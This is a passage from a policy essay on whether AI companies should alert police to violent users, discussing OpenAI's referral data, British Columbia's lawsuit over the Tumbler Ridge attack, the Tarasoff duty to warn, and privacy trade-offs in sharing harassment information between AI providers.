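It is hard to tell how often such policies lead to a referral. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation for the first half of 2026, but it gives no number for OpenAI's own referrals of violent users to the police. On 3 December, 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies to have humans review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They complained that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police.

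British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, asking a court to hold that the company had a legal duty to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge attack. The province says a single phone call could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*). It alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended the call and its leaders declined. No court has tested these claims or applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

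The province relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case. A psychiatric patient told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They alerted the campus police, who questioned him and let him go. He later killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person once they know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Lior counts 29 US states that now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that do neither.

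Lior favours a narrow duty of this kind for AI companies. A therapist who gives a warning breaks a strict duty of confidentiality, while a chatbot company owes its users a weaker one. Courts could also ask the familiar question of whether a company acted carelessly once it knew of a danger, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a defective product.

The objections are substantial, and Lior sets out most of them. Trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and moderators have less training. Companies have so many users, and people talk about violence so often, that false alarms would be common. A broad duty could push companies to watch everyone more closely, or to stop looking so that they have nothing to report. Lior thinks courts would reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that requiring companies to monitor and report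 private conversations raises serious concerns under Canada's Charter of Rights, and that regulators should address chatbot design. Many users also dislike the idea. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger when OpenAI disclosed that its reviewers could do this.

The province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If that claim succeeds, a company that publishes a detailed referral policy may take on more legal risk than one that promises nothing, which could discourage openness. A law that applied to every company would remove the advantage of promising nothing. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes mandatory reporting of clear threats, with an independent body of experts to decide the difficult cases.

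The *Tarasoff* test requires an identifiable victim. That is hard to establish in many chatbot cases, but in a campaign of polite messages the operator has named the victim. Nothing in 90 emails about homework suggests violence, however, so neither *Tarasoff* nor OpenAI's referral threshold would apply. A provider should still refer the case to the police if the file contains a threat or signs that someone is following the teacher. Otherwise, it is better to give the teacher a reference number for the saved file, which the police could use to request the data through legal process, and let the teacher decide whether to contact them. Some targets have good reason not to involve the police, who may be behind the campaign if the target is a dissident.

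### Sharing between companies

When an operator divides the work between providers, the obvious remedy is for companies to share information, which they already do to some extent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that the company publishes case studies because threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Anthropic publishes its findings and also shares intelligence with industry partners. Its September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance, but has no separate category for harassment.

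The information companies share about a cyberattack mostly describes the attacker. Anthropic's report, for instance, lists the names of malicious programs and a web domain that criminals registered. Another company can search for these without learning anything about the victims. The teacher's harasser uses ordinary mailboxes and an ordinary agent, so the most useful thing to search for is the teacher's name.

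Sharing a target's name can harm the person it is meant to protect. Suppose a woman has moved to escape an ex-partner, and a provider asks 12 other companies whether they have seen a campaign against her. Staff at all 12 can then learn that she is a target. To distinguish her from other people with the same name, the provider has to include a second detail, such as her employer or her town, which is what the ex-partner wants to know. Hashing these details wouldn't help, since every member of the scheme could still hash a guess and check whether it matches.

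Sharing the operator's details instead, such as a payment card or phone number, avoids exposing the target, but it also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a reporter a harasser and 12 others copy the label, she loses access to all their agents at once and has to appeal to each company. Companies should at most treat another company's label as a reason to open their own file.

Companies also face legal and practical obstacles to comparing logs. They promise their customers confidentiality, European privacy law limits what they can do with data about people who aren't customers, and some keep no logs. Their rules differ too, so one company may classify a message as harassment when another would treat it as an ordinary complaint.

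An arrangement controlled by the target would avoid some of these problems. The first company to confirm a pattern could give the teacher a long random case number. The teacher would pass it to any other company that might hold evidence, and the companies could compare their counts under that number without a shared list of names that someone could steal or search. Two companies with 120 acts each would discover that they had 240 between them. This is only a proposal. Someone who stole the number could try to follow the case, so the teacher would need to be able to cancel it. The arrangement also wouldn't help a target who doesn't yet suspect that the messages are connected.
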